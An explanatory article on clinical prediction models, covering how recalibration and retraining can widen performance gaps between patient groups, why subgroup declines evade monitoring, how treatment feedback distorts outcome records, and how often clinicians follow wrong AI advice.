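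The study trained the models on cases from 2013 only, then measured their performance in every quarter from 2014 to 2023, for Black and White patients and for women and men. It ran each model in two versions, one of which never changed. Software tracked the other version's calibration across the whole patient population and recalibrated it when calibration got worse. Over the ten years, the software recalibrated the mortality model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

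The pneumonia model began with an AUC of 0.85, a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 81%. Its accuracy and specificity then fell for both Black and White patients, but they fell more for Black patients, and the gap between the groups widened (P < 0.01). Recalibration improved the results for both groups, but the gap remained.

In the 2013 test data, this model was 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients than for White patients, so a one-time check that year would not have found lower accuracy for Black patients. Their accuracy then fell more steeply, which presumably erased this small advantage and then turned it into a disadvantage.

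Only about 2% of patients developed pneumonia, so accuracy here is almost the same as specificity. Black patients received a larger share of false alarms over time, which may lead to unnecessary tests or treatment, or perhaps to a decision against an operation that would have gone well. The decline in accuracy does not mean that the model missed more of their pneumonia.

The other comparisons came out in almost every possible way:

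| Model and groups | Measure | Gap without updates | Gap with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, Black and White patients | Accuracy, specificity | Widened | Still widened |
| Readmission, Black and White patients | Accuracy, calibration | Mostly stable | Mostly stable |
| Readmission, women and men | Accuracy, specificity | Widened | Returned to near its initial size |
| Mortality, women and men | Accuracy, specificity | Widened | Widened less |
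| Pneumonia, women and men | Accuracy, specificity | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Pneumonia, women and men | Calibration | Narrowed | Stable, but larger in later years than without updates |

The readmission model is a case of overall decline without fairness drift by race. Its performance deteriorated more than that of the other two models, yet it did so about equally for Black and White patients. (Calibration gaps by race did increase in 2023 for both readmission and pneumonia.)

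The pneumonia model was 9 percentage points more accurate for women than for men from the start, and this gap grew. The calibration gap shrank, but only because calibration got worse for men and stayed the same for women. When the updates restored the men's calibration, the gap widened again, so a hospital that judged the update by the calibration gap alone would have rejected an improvement.

Davis and colleagues say in their discussion that the updates somewhat reduced the remaining accuracy gap for women and men in the pneumonia model, but their own statistical test found no effect (P = 0.73 to 0.75).

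A performance gap between groups also reversed in a model from outside hospitals. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Childhood Stunting in Bangladesh* (2026) tested a model on later national surveys. The model performed better for urban children than for rural children in the development data, but better for rural children in the 2018 and 2022 surveys. The performance gap between girls and boys narrowed in those later surveys.

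The veterans' data limit what can be concluded from these patterns. Ninety-one per cent of the cases involved men. The 2014–2023 data contain 36,750 cases of pneumonia, or about 940 per quarter, so fewer than 90 per quarter would have been in women. With so few cases, a quarterly estimate of the model's sensitivity for women is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Groups other than Black and White patients were too small to analyse.

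Davis and colleagues also call the work exploratory. They tested many combinations of outcome, group and measure without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a significance threshold of 0.01 instead of the usual 0.05. They looked for straight-line trends, which can miss a gap that opens and closes again. They give figures for the significance of the trends but show the trends themselves in graphs, so it is hard to tell whether the pneumonia gap was large enough to matter to patients. No clinician acted on these predictions. The results are good evidence that fairness drift occurs, but weak evidence about how common or harmful it is.

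### How an update can widen a gap

Recalibration corrects the risk that a system reports for each score. If patients with a score of 20% turn out to have a 15% risk, the system will report 15% for them instead. Every patient with that score gets the same correction, so recalibration cannot distinguish between two groups whose risks now differ at that score.

In a hypothetical example, a system gives 1,000 patients a risk of 20% each and sends an alert for any risk of 18% or more. Of these patients, 900 belong to a majority group and 100 to a minority group. A new treatment reduces the majority's true risk to 14%. The minority's clinic has not adopted the treatment, and its patients have become sicker, so their true risk has risen to 24%.

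1. The system's predictions for the majority are 6 points too high, and for the minority they are 4 points too low. The gap between the sizes of these errors is 2 points.
2. The software that tracks calibration compares totals. The system predicted 200 cases and there were 150 (126 in the majority and 24 in the minority), so the software calls for an update.
3. The update changes the reported risk from 20% to 15%, which is the average over all 1,000 patients.
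4. For the majority, the error shrinks from 6 points to 1. For the minority it grows from 4 points to 9. The gap is now 8 points.
5. Since 15% is below the threshold, the alerts stop for everyone. For the majority this is right. But in the minority, 24 of 100 patients will have the outcome and none of them will set off an alert.
6. The next check finds 150 predicted cases and 150 actual ones, and concludes that calibration is perfect.

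The update minimises total error, and nine tenths of the patients determine where that minimum lies. Calibration for the minority therefore gets worse without anyone intending it or making a calculation error. Davis and colleagues think the same imbalance probably explains why their pneumonia updates helped men more than women, since men outnumbered women ten to one. Unlike the update in this example, however, theirs did not make calibration worse for women.

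Updates can also improve a model's overall accuracy while causing it to miss more cases. Without updates, the readmission model identified a growing share of readmissions over the years. Recalibration improved its accuracy and calibration but lowered its sensitivity below the starting level. This is probably because readmissions fell from 9.3% of cases in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023, so the updates lowered the predicted risks and fewer patients exceeded the fixed threshold.

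One remedy is to recalibrate the system separately for each group. This requires the system to know which group a patient belongs to, which again raises the dispute over using race as an input. It also requires enough cases in each group. With 24 cases among 100 minority patients, the group's true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 33%, so a separate correction might introduce a new error.

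### Retraining and new data

Retraining changes more than recalibration does because it refits the model's weights, so it can correct for a change in what an input means. The developer has to decide which patients' data to use. Data from recent patients reflect current practice, but data from all past patients provide a larger sample, especially of small groups. Zhou and colleagues found that using the full history was often better, though using only recent years could work better in some datasets.

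Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, examined what this choice does to subgroups. They used glucose readings from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, most of them children, to predict weeks with more than three episodes of severely high blood sugar. They divided each of four datasets into six batches in order of time and compared four strategies. The table gives the average gap in sensitivity between the two halves of each comparison, in percentage points:

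| Groups compared | No retraining | Latest batch only | Random sample of past data | All past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 21 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Age | 16 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Caregiver's education | 25 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Household income | 19 | 19 | 17 | 17 |

Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on the latest batch alone consistently amplified the disparities. Their averages only partly support this. That strategy had the largest gap by age but the smallest by sex, and its gap by education was smaller than with no retraining. The evidence for using past data is stronger, because both strategies that did so had smaller gaps than no retraining in all four comparisons, as well as higher AUCs.

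They also counted how often retraining flipped a prediction, changing the same patient's week from high risk to low risk or the reverse. Flips can be frequent in one group even when the AUC stays the same. More than a fifth of predictions flipped for 5.4% of participants from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. The same was true for 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger children.

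These differences involve very few people. The figures for girls and boys were 5.2% and 4.2%, a difference of two or three children in a sample of this size. The models were also weak, with average AUCs between 0.59 and 0.65. Models that separate patients this poorly may well flip their predictions more often than models a hospital would use.

A safeguard can also affect some groups more than others. Bilionis and colleagues had the system withhold its prediction when a case looked too different from the training data. It withheld predictions in more than a tenth of weeks for 8.4% of participants from lower-income households, compared with 5.3% of those from higher-income households.

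An update that adds a new input can by itself disadvantage patients who lack that input. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) tested such updates at two hospitals. Suppose the new input is a blood test. Doctors order it mostly for patients they are worried about, so having had the test is a sign of risk, whatever the result. The updated model uses that sign and ranks untested patients lower. If staff can respond only to the patients at the top of the list, an untested patient may fall out of the top group even though her condition hasn't changed.

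Overall, the updates caught more patients who needed attention. They were also better calibrated for the untested patients, so the lower scores were not simply mistakes. However, an early alert may be most useful to patients whom doctors have not yet investigated, and the updates move alerts away from them. Only a study of patients in care could establish whether this harms them. Because doctors order tests unevenly across groups, the loss of alerts may also differ by race, sex or age. At one of the two hospitals, a gap remained for one group.

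Small subgroups make it hard to tell whether an update has narrowed a gap in accuracy. The veterans' data include about 90 women with pneumonia per quarter. Even if the model's true sensitivity were the same for both sexes, chance alone would typically produce a measured gap of about 4 percentage points each quarter. Averaging the absolute gap over many quarters does not remove this error, because absolute values are never negative and so cannot cancel out.

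*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) examined audits that compare an updated model with the original on the same patients in each period. It warns that an apparent reduction in a gap between groups may be due to sampling, and that an organisation could be reassured about its updates even though the true gap had widened. It recommends that auditors use a statistical method suited to how they sampled the patients and state how large a reduction must be before they will claim one.

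## Why can a decline in one group go unnoticed?

A hospital could look for such declines by calculating the system's sensitivity for every subgroup each quarter. But sensitivity depends only on patients who have the outcome, and a small subgroup has few of them.

A hypothetical hospital has 10,000 inpatients a quarter. About 200 of them (2%) deteriorate, and the system flags 80% of these in time. Of the 10,000 inpatients, 800 (8%) need an interpreter, and 16 of those deteriorate. Then the hospital introduces an admission form that records less of what these patients report, and the system's sensitivity for them falls to 65%.

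| | Missed before | Missed after | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who need an interpreter | 3.2 of 16 | 5.6 of 16 | 80% | 65% |
| All other patients | 36.8 of 184 | 36.8 of 184 | 80% | 80% |
| Whole hospital | 40 of 200 | 42.4 of 200 | 80% | 78.8% |

Overall sensitivity falls by only 1.2 percentage points. In any quarter, the measured figure typically differs from its true value by nearly 3 points through chance alone, so this fall would not stand out. A statistical test of the overall figure would detect it in about 6% of quarters.

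### Testing the subgroup

Even when a hospital tests the subgroup separately, it can take a long time to detect a decline. An exact binomial test calculates the probability of seeing at least the observed number of misses if sensitivity were still 80%. At a one-sided 2.5% level, it raises an alarm only if that probability is at most 2.5%. With 16 cases per quarter, the probability of seven or more misses is 2.7%, so an alarm requires eight. If sensitivity is really 65%, eight or more misses occur in about 16% of quarters, so the hospital would wait more than six quarters on average for an alarm.

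(The strict cut-off matters here. If the hospital accepted a 2.7% false alarm rate and investigated at seven misses, it would detect the fall in 31% of quarters.)

Pooling four quarters of data provides 64 cases and raises the chance of detecting the decline to 77%, compared with a 50% chance of at least one alarm from four separate quarterly tests. But the hospital has to wait a year for the pooled result, and during that year the system misses about 22 patients in the subgroup instead of the 13 it would have missed without the decline. The 77% also assumes that all four quarters come after the decline. If two come before it, the chance is only about 30%.

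The hospital also has no particular reason to watch patients who need an interpreter. It might test twenty subgroups, defined by age, sex, language, ward and so on. If nothing had changed in any of them, and the tests were independent, twenty pooled tests would still produce at least one false alarm about 36% of the time. The usual correction divides the 2.5% by twenty, which makes each test much stricter:

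| Test | Misses needed for an alarm | Chance of detecting the fall | Chance of a false alarm per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 8 of 16 | 16% | 0.7% |
| Four quarters pooled | 20 of 64 | 77% | 2.2% |
| One quarter, corrected for twenty subgroups | 10 of 16 | 2% | 0.02% |
| Four quarters pooled, corrected for twenty subgroups | 24 of 64 | 38% | 0.1% |

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues point out in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023) that the hospital has to correct for repeated tests over time as well as for the number of subgroups. They add that such tests work well only if the listed subgroups overlap with the one whose accuracy is declining. Here, a hospital that tested by ethnicity but not by language might spread the 16 cases over several groups and detect no decline in any of them.

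A rise in false alarms is much easier to detect than a rise in missed cases, because the subgroup has 784 patients a quarter who do not deteriorate. If specificity fell from 90% to 85%, a test would detect it in nearly every quarter. The rate of missed cases can be hard to estimate even with national data. In the national veterans' data for 2013, Davis and colleagues could say only that the pneumonia model's sensitivity was between 1 and 34 percentage points lower for women than for men.

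### What the clinicians see

Suppose the hospital has 40 clinicians who share the patients equally. Each sees 250 patients a quarter, of whom 20 need an interpreter. The fall in sensitivity adds 2.4 missed patients a quarter across the hospital, or about one extra per clinician every four years.

During those four years, a clinician would see about 17 patients whose deterioration the system missed. On average, 2.2 of them would need an interpreter, compared with 1.3 if sensitivity for this group had stayed at 80%. More than half of clinicians would see no missed patients who needed an interpreter in the first year after sensitivity fell. Even an attentive clinician could not find the pattern in so few cases.

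A clinician who finds a patient in the affected group deteriorating may not recognize a missed alert, because she would have to think to check whether one should have come earlier. By the time she does, the patient may be on another ward, under someone else's care.

Clinicians are more likely to notice a decline when a few of them care for most of the subgroup. If four clinicians saw all 800 patients who need an interpreter, each would encounter five or six missed patients a year instead of about three. They might suspect a problem, especially if they compared cases, but a difference of that size could still be due to chance.

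### Would clearer feedback help?

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, that gave participants far better evidence than a hospital ward provides. Each physician imagined treating a fictitious rare disease with a fictitious drug whose effectiveness was unproven. The physician saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug, and the screen immediately showed whether the patient had recovered.

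The classification was wrong, because the drug worked equally well for both types of patient. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

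| | Experiment 1, "high sensitivity" | Experiment 1, "low sensitivity" | Experiment 2, "high sensitivity" | Experiment 2, "low sensitivity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug much more often to patients labeled "high sensitivity", and after 60 outcomes they still believed it worked better for those patients. In the first experiment, they withheld an effective drug from nearly half of the "low sensitivity" patients, who would have benefited just as much. In the second, they also believed that an ineffective drug worked. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, in a study that did not attribute the classification to AI. So the effect probably isn't specific to AI, and medical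 training does not seem to protect against it.

The physicians' own decisions partly explain the result. In the first experiment, they treated "high sensitivity" patients more often, so more of those patients recovered: about 65%, compared with 48% of "low sensitivity" patients. A physician who only counted recoveries under each label would have concluded that the labels were right. To see the error, the physician had to compare the two labels separately among treated and untreated patients, while keeping four running totals in mind. There were only about three untreated "high sensitivity" patients per physician.

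That explanation does not work for the second experiment, where overall recovery was the same under both labels. Many physicians there may have rated how often treated patients recovered, without considering how often untreated ones did. The average ratings for "high sensitivity" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered in both experiments. The scale also exaggerates the error somewhat, because nobody could give a rating below the correct answer of 0.

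How much of this was a mistake is debatable. Each physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. Recovery rates in groups that small can easily differ by 14 percentage points by chance, so a physician who already trusted the classification had no strong reason to abandon it. Vinas and colleagues didn't tell the physicians how the AI system worked or whether anyone had validated it, and they concede that deferring to it might be reasonable for someone who knows nothing else about a disease. The ratings in the second experiment are harder to defend on these grounds, because a drug that made no difference got an average rating of 68 or 47.

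Clinicians in practice know the diseases they treat and can examine the patient, so they might do better than the participants. Apart from the recruitment platform's filter, the experiments relied on participants' own statements that they were doctors. Nobody tested the most obvious form of clearer feedback, a table of recovery rates by label and treatment. Still, most of these physicians did not correct a wrong classification even when they saw immediate, accurate outcomes, one patient at a time. On a real ward, outcomes come later, and clinicians never learn some of them.

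### Late outcomes, missing groups and selective tests

So far the example has assumed that the hospital's records correctly show who deteriorated and who needed an interpreter. Often they don't.

Some outcomes are known only after a delay. A hospital that tracks deaths within 30 days cannot finish counting them for a quarter's patients until a month after the quarter ends, which is why Davis and colleagues left out operations from the last three months of 2023. If the outcome is death within a year, the first pooled result that covers four full quarters after a decline comes two years after the decline.

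Group labels can be missing too. If the hospital fails to record that a quarter of these patients need an interpreter, a year's data contain 48 identifiable cases instead of 64, and the chance of detecting the fall drops from 77% to 65%. This assumes that the unlabelled patients are like the others, but the system may do worst for them, since systems can be less accurate for patients with incomplete records. The hospital would then be testing the part of the subgroup with the smaller decline.

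A more misleading fault arises when doctors order the confirming test mainly for patients the system has flagged. Statisticians call this verification bias, and Feng and colleagues trace its description back to 1983. Suppose the outcome is an infection that only a laboratory test can confirm. Again there are 16 cases in the subgroup, and the system flags 65% of them, or 10.4. Doctors test everyone it flags, but only half of the 5.6 cases it misses. The record contains 13.2 cases, of which the system flagged 10.4, so its sensitivity appears to be 79% instead of 65%.

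This is almost the same as the 80% that the hospital measured before the system went live, when alerts could not yet affect who got tested. The record therefore doesn't show the decline, and it doesn't include the 2.8 patients whose infection nobody diagnosed.

Comparing the subgroup with other patients would still reveal a difference if doctors tested half of the missed cases in both groups. The system's recorded sensitivity would then be 89% for other patients, 10 points higher than for patients who need an interpreter. But if doctors test only a quarter of the missed cases among patients who need an interpreter, the recorded sensitivity for that subgroup rises to 88%. The system therefore appears to work better for these patients when doctors investigate them less often.

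### When treatment makes a correct alert look false

When an alert leads to treatment that prevents the predicted event, the record shows a flagged patient who stayed well, just as it would after a false alarm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a system that predicts whether patients with sepsis will have a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians respond to an alert with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure holds, and the prediction seems too pessimistic.

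Before the new admission form, the system in the imagined hospital raises 800 alerts a quarter. Staff treat every patient it flags, and the treatment prevents half of the deteriorations that would otherwise follow.

| | If nobody had acted on the alerts | In the hospital's record |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, deteriorated | 160 | 80 |
| Flagged, did not deteriorate | 640 | 720 |
| Not flagged, deteriorated | 40 | 40 |
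| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 10% |

The model performs as well as it did before and 80 patients have avoided harm, but its measured sensitivity has fallen sharply and nine out of ten alerts are counted as wrong.

Successful treatment can hide a decline in one group. Suppose the admission form has lowered sensitivity to 65% for patients who need an interpreter, and that their treatment starts too late to prevent anything because staff wait for the interpreter. Their recorded sensitivity is correct, at 65%. For everyone else, treatment prevents some of the predicted events, so recorded sensitivity is 67% instead of the true 80%. The recorded gap between the groups is therefore 2 points, when the true gap is 15. An auditor might well conclude that the system performs similarly for both groups and has become worse for everyone.

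The distortion can be extreme. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, took a published model that predicts deterioration and, without changing the model, altered the recorded outcomes as if clinicians had acted on its alerts. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the apparent AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, far worse than guessing. That makes sense if treatment saves nearly everyone with a high score, because the patients who still deteriorate then mostly have low scores. Hospitals are unlikely to have treatments that good. But in a separate simulation of a million patients, raising the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points was enough to make the observed sensitivity about 40% too low in relative terms, and the positive predictive value about 65% too low. The paper's proposed correction requires a sound estimate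 of how much the treatment itself reduces the risk.

The opposite error is also possible, because a model can stay accurate while causing harm. If a model predicts that certain patients will do badly whatever anyone does, clinicians may withhold treatment from them, and the patients then do badly. Something similar happened on a small scale in the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, where physicians gave "low sensitivity" patients the drug less often and fewer of them recovered. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), which examines such models, argues that a higher AUC after deployment therefore does not prove benefit, nor does a lower one prove harm. It also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. If patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome 20% of the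 time with or without the model, using it has not changed what happens to them.

To avoid this problem, a hospital might check predictions only in patients who got no extra treatment, since the system did not alter their outcomes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, simulated this approach with different levels of clinician trust in the model. At the highest level, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and hardly anyone below it. When the true risks changed most among high-risk patients, greater trust made the monitoring take much longer to raise an alarm, because so few of those patients remained untreated. When the risks changed as much among low-risk patients, trust made little difference. Hospitals where clinicians follow a system closely may therefore take longer to discover that it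 has become inaccurate for the patients it flags most.

### Retraining on altered outcomes

These faults in the record matter even more when a developer trains the next version of the model on it. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) describe a loop in which clinicians change their decisions because of an imperfect system, and this changes the outcomes in future data. Their later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), warns that updates can amplify a model's errors.

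In the laboratory test example, a model that learns from the record will estimate the subgroup's infection rate at 1.65% instead of 2% and flag fewer patients in that subgroup. The next record will probably contain even fewer of the group's infections.

Successful treatment can also distort the training data. A pattern of test results that used to precede death now often precedes recovery, because the alert led to treatment. Unless the record includes the alert and the treatment it led to, a new model will learn that the pattern is less dangerous than it is. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this with the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022).

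In one simulation, researchers divided intensive care records into ten periods and trained a model to predict death. In each period, they changed the outcomes of some patients the model had correctly flagged, as if treatment had saved them, and then retrained it. They set the alert threshold to find 90% of deaths. When treatment saved 5% of the correctly flagged patients, one round of retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 44% to 27%. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the published version of the study reports that models lost between 9% and 39% of their specificity after one retraining.

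The fall from 44% to 27% was larger than typical. Specificity varied a lot between periods, and its average over all rounds fell from 60% to 48%. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that clinicians would neglect 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as low risk, and that these patients would die. This neglect might account for much of the fall. If 50 out of 1,000 patients die, saving 5% of those flagged changes only about two records, while the assumed neglect changes about four. That would help to explain why saving ten times as many flagged patients lowered the average specificity only a little further, to 41%.

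One model can also distort the data used to train another. In a second simulation, a hospital first used a model that predicts acute kidney injury, which sometimes leads to death. Preventing kidney injuries also prevented some deaths, and a new model for predicting death was then trained on those records. The new model's AUC never fell by more than about 4%, but its specificity fell from 63% to 58% when the first model's alerts prevented 5% of the injuries it correctly predicted, and to 54% when they prevented half.

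Vaid and colleagues tried leaving out the patients whose treatment had followed a prediction, and separately adding a marker for them. Neither method fully repaired the models, and both require the hospital to know who those patients are. A hospital may not know which outcomes an earlier model has influenced. In Scotland, family doctors can see the third version of a score that predicts emergency admissions, and may act on it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, which describes the fourth version, lists this as a practical problem for developing and deploying new versions.

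Retraining can still improve a model. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model for emergency patients on six years of later data. Its average AUC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. This is good evidence that a retrained model can adapt to changes in patients and practice. But because this was a simulation, no predictions reached clinicians or affected outcomes, so the study did not test what happens when the model's own alerts cause some of those changes.

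## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice?

Because a hospital's records can hide a decline, patients in the affected group depend on their clinicians to catch each error when it occurs. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) defines two ways a system can mislead a clinician. In an error of commission, the clinician follows a wrong recommendation despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Some medical papers use the second term differently. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), an omission error means that a physician rejected a correct suggestion.

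Most experiments have tested errors of commission, in which clinicians follow wrong advice. But most of the patients who deteriorated at Stanford set off no alert, so clinicians using an early warning score may have many more chances to make errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

### Why clinicians defer to a system

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and more than one may be at work in the same decision.

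One reason clinicians follow wrong advice is that checking it means repeating part of the work the system was supposed to save. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an argument from aviation research that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. Skipping the check rarely does harm if a system is right for most patients, but it is dangerous in a subgroup for which the system is often wrong. Deference also increases as an output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

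Clinicians also learn to trust a system from its correct outputs.

A clinician who anchors on a suggested diagnosis may make a real effort to check it, but starts from that diagnosis and looks for features that fit it. Whether clinicians see the suggestion before or after forming their own diagnosis probably matters. In Harada and colleagues' experiment, most interns said they read the AI system's list of diagnoses before thinking of their own, while most of the more senior physicians said they thought of their own first.

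Divided attention is the least tested of these explanations. A clinician watching a patient, a screen and a series of prompts has less working memory for each. Van Zyl argues that this overload leads to quicker and shallower reasoning, but bases the argument on general theories of mental load.

### Experiments with wrong recommendations

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

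Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the system's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists miscategorized more than half of those mammograms.

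The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation reported in Diagnostic Imaging. They might have misjudged some of the 12 even without the system. A wrong category also does not always lead to a wrong decision, since women in either category 1 or category 2 return to routine screening.

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues tested 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant saw eight chest X-rays online, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. Two of the suggestions were wrong. The researchers randomly varied which cases had wrong advice, so differences in case difficulty cannot explain the results.

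Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both wrong diagnoses and 28% accepted both. Among the other physicians, 17% rejected both and 42% accepted both. The rest of each group accepted one, so on average the radiologists followed wrong advice about 50% of the time and the other physicians about 62%. Both groups probably made more errors than this, because any rejection of a wrong diagnosis counted as correct, even if the physician's alternative was also wrong.

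Human experts had written all the advice, but the experiment attributed it to an AI system half the time and to an experienced radiologist the other half. The label made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but its errors still misled them. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to accept advice, whatever its source.

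Researchers have studied nurses less than doctors, although nurses are often the first to see an alert. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through a paid online panel for *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases and accepted or rejected an AI recommendation for each. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. After each case, participants saw whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost points.

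Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and did not accept 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). These figures count 50 unrecorded answers as rejections, and excluding them raises acceptance of wrong advice to 52%. Participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they made the right choice in 66% of cases, compared with 52% if they had rejected every recommendation. They also rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in correct ones on a seven-point scale.

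The feedback does not seem to have helped much. All 68 participants saw four correct recommendations and then a wrong one, which 28 (41%) accepted. Acceptance was higher across all the wrong recommendations, even though some came after repeated warnings that the system was unreliable. The later cases may have been harder to judge, but the result resembles that of Vinas and colleagues, whose physicians kept believing a wrong classification after seeing 60 outcomes.

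Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, designed a randomised trial to measure automation bias among physicians using ChatGPT-4o. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. They worked through six written cases and could consult the model's suggestions or ignore them. One group received unmodified suggestions, while the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. The group given the errors reasoned less accurately, despite their training.

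The training did not fully protect these physicians from wrong advice, even though they were free to ignore the model. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it is unknown whether training made them less vulnerable. The researchers planted the errors, so a newer model that makes fewer mistakes would not in itself invalidate the result, though physicians would encounter wrong advice less often.

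### When the system gives no prompt

In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme examined 60 sets of mammograms, once with AI prompts and once without. The system missed some of the cancers and so gave no prompt for them. Readers found a median of 71% of these cancers unaided and 39% with the system.

This is some of the clearest evidence of harm, because the same readers saw the same cancers under both conditions. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers with AI prompts were less likely to fix their gaze on the missed cancers and looked at them for less time, so many of the extra misses may have happened before the reader made a conscious judgment. Asking radiologists to think harder about the system's suggestions would not help them find a cancer the system never marked.

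The study was small, and the researchers included far more system errors in the test set than a screening reader would normally see. The 32-point fall applies only to cancers that the system missed, so it does not account for those the system helped readers find.

### How much would clinicians have got wrong anyway?

A clinician who agrees with wrong advice has not necessarily followed it. In Harada and colleagues' experiment, 22 physicians read 16 cases and listed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Half of them also saw a list of ten diagnoses from an AI system, and in eight of the cases that list omitted the correct one. In those eight cases, 56% of the diagnoses given by physicians who saw the list appeared on it, but the figure was only about 15 percentage points lower among physicians who did not see it. Most of the agreement therefore came from physicians independently reaching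 the same wrong diagnoses as the system.

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured this baseline for each participant. They asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. The dermatologists first gave an answer on a sliding scale without help, then saw the system's answer and could change their own. The researchers told them that the system was about 80% accurate, and made it wrong for 5 of the 24 lesions. The published counts give these results:

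| | System right (4,237 decisions) | System wrong (1,115 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the advice | 67.3% | 51.0% |
| Correct after seeing the advice | 70.5% | 43.9% |

Wrong advice did harm here too, but it led the dermatologists to abandon only 82 of their 569 correct answers (14%). The five lesions were also harder than the others. If the experiment had recorded only final answers, the difference of nearly 27 points between right and wrong advice could have been attributed entirely to the advice, although 16 of those points were there before anyone saw it.

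This independence also led dermatologists to reject correct advice. When they were wrong and the system was right, they switched to the correct answer only 10% of the time. They kept a wrong answer despite correct advice in 1,245 decisions, 15 times as many as those in which they gave up a correct answer. Their overall accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9% with the advice, while the system alone was right for 79% of the lesions.

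Several features of the experiment might explain the low reliance. The dermatologists averaged about 15 years' experience, and Küper and colleagues found that more experienced participants relied less on the system. They also had to answer before seeing any advice, which would tend to anchor them to their first answer, whereas Gaube and colleagues showed the advice together with the X-ray. The scoring counted an answer near the middle of the scale as wrong, so it missed some smaller changes of mind. But on average the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards the system's answer, so reliance was low on that measure too.

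### When following the system helps

The best evidence that clinicians benefit from a system comes from breast screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the usual two radiologists. Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and that AI support cut the reading workload by 44%.

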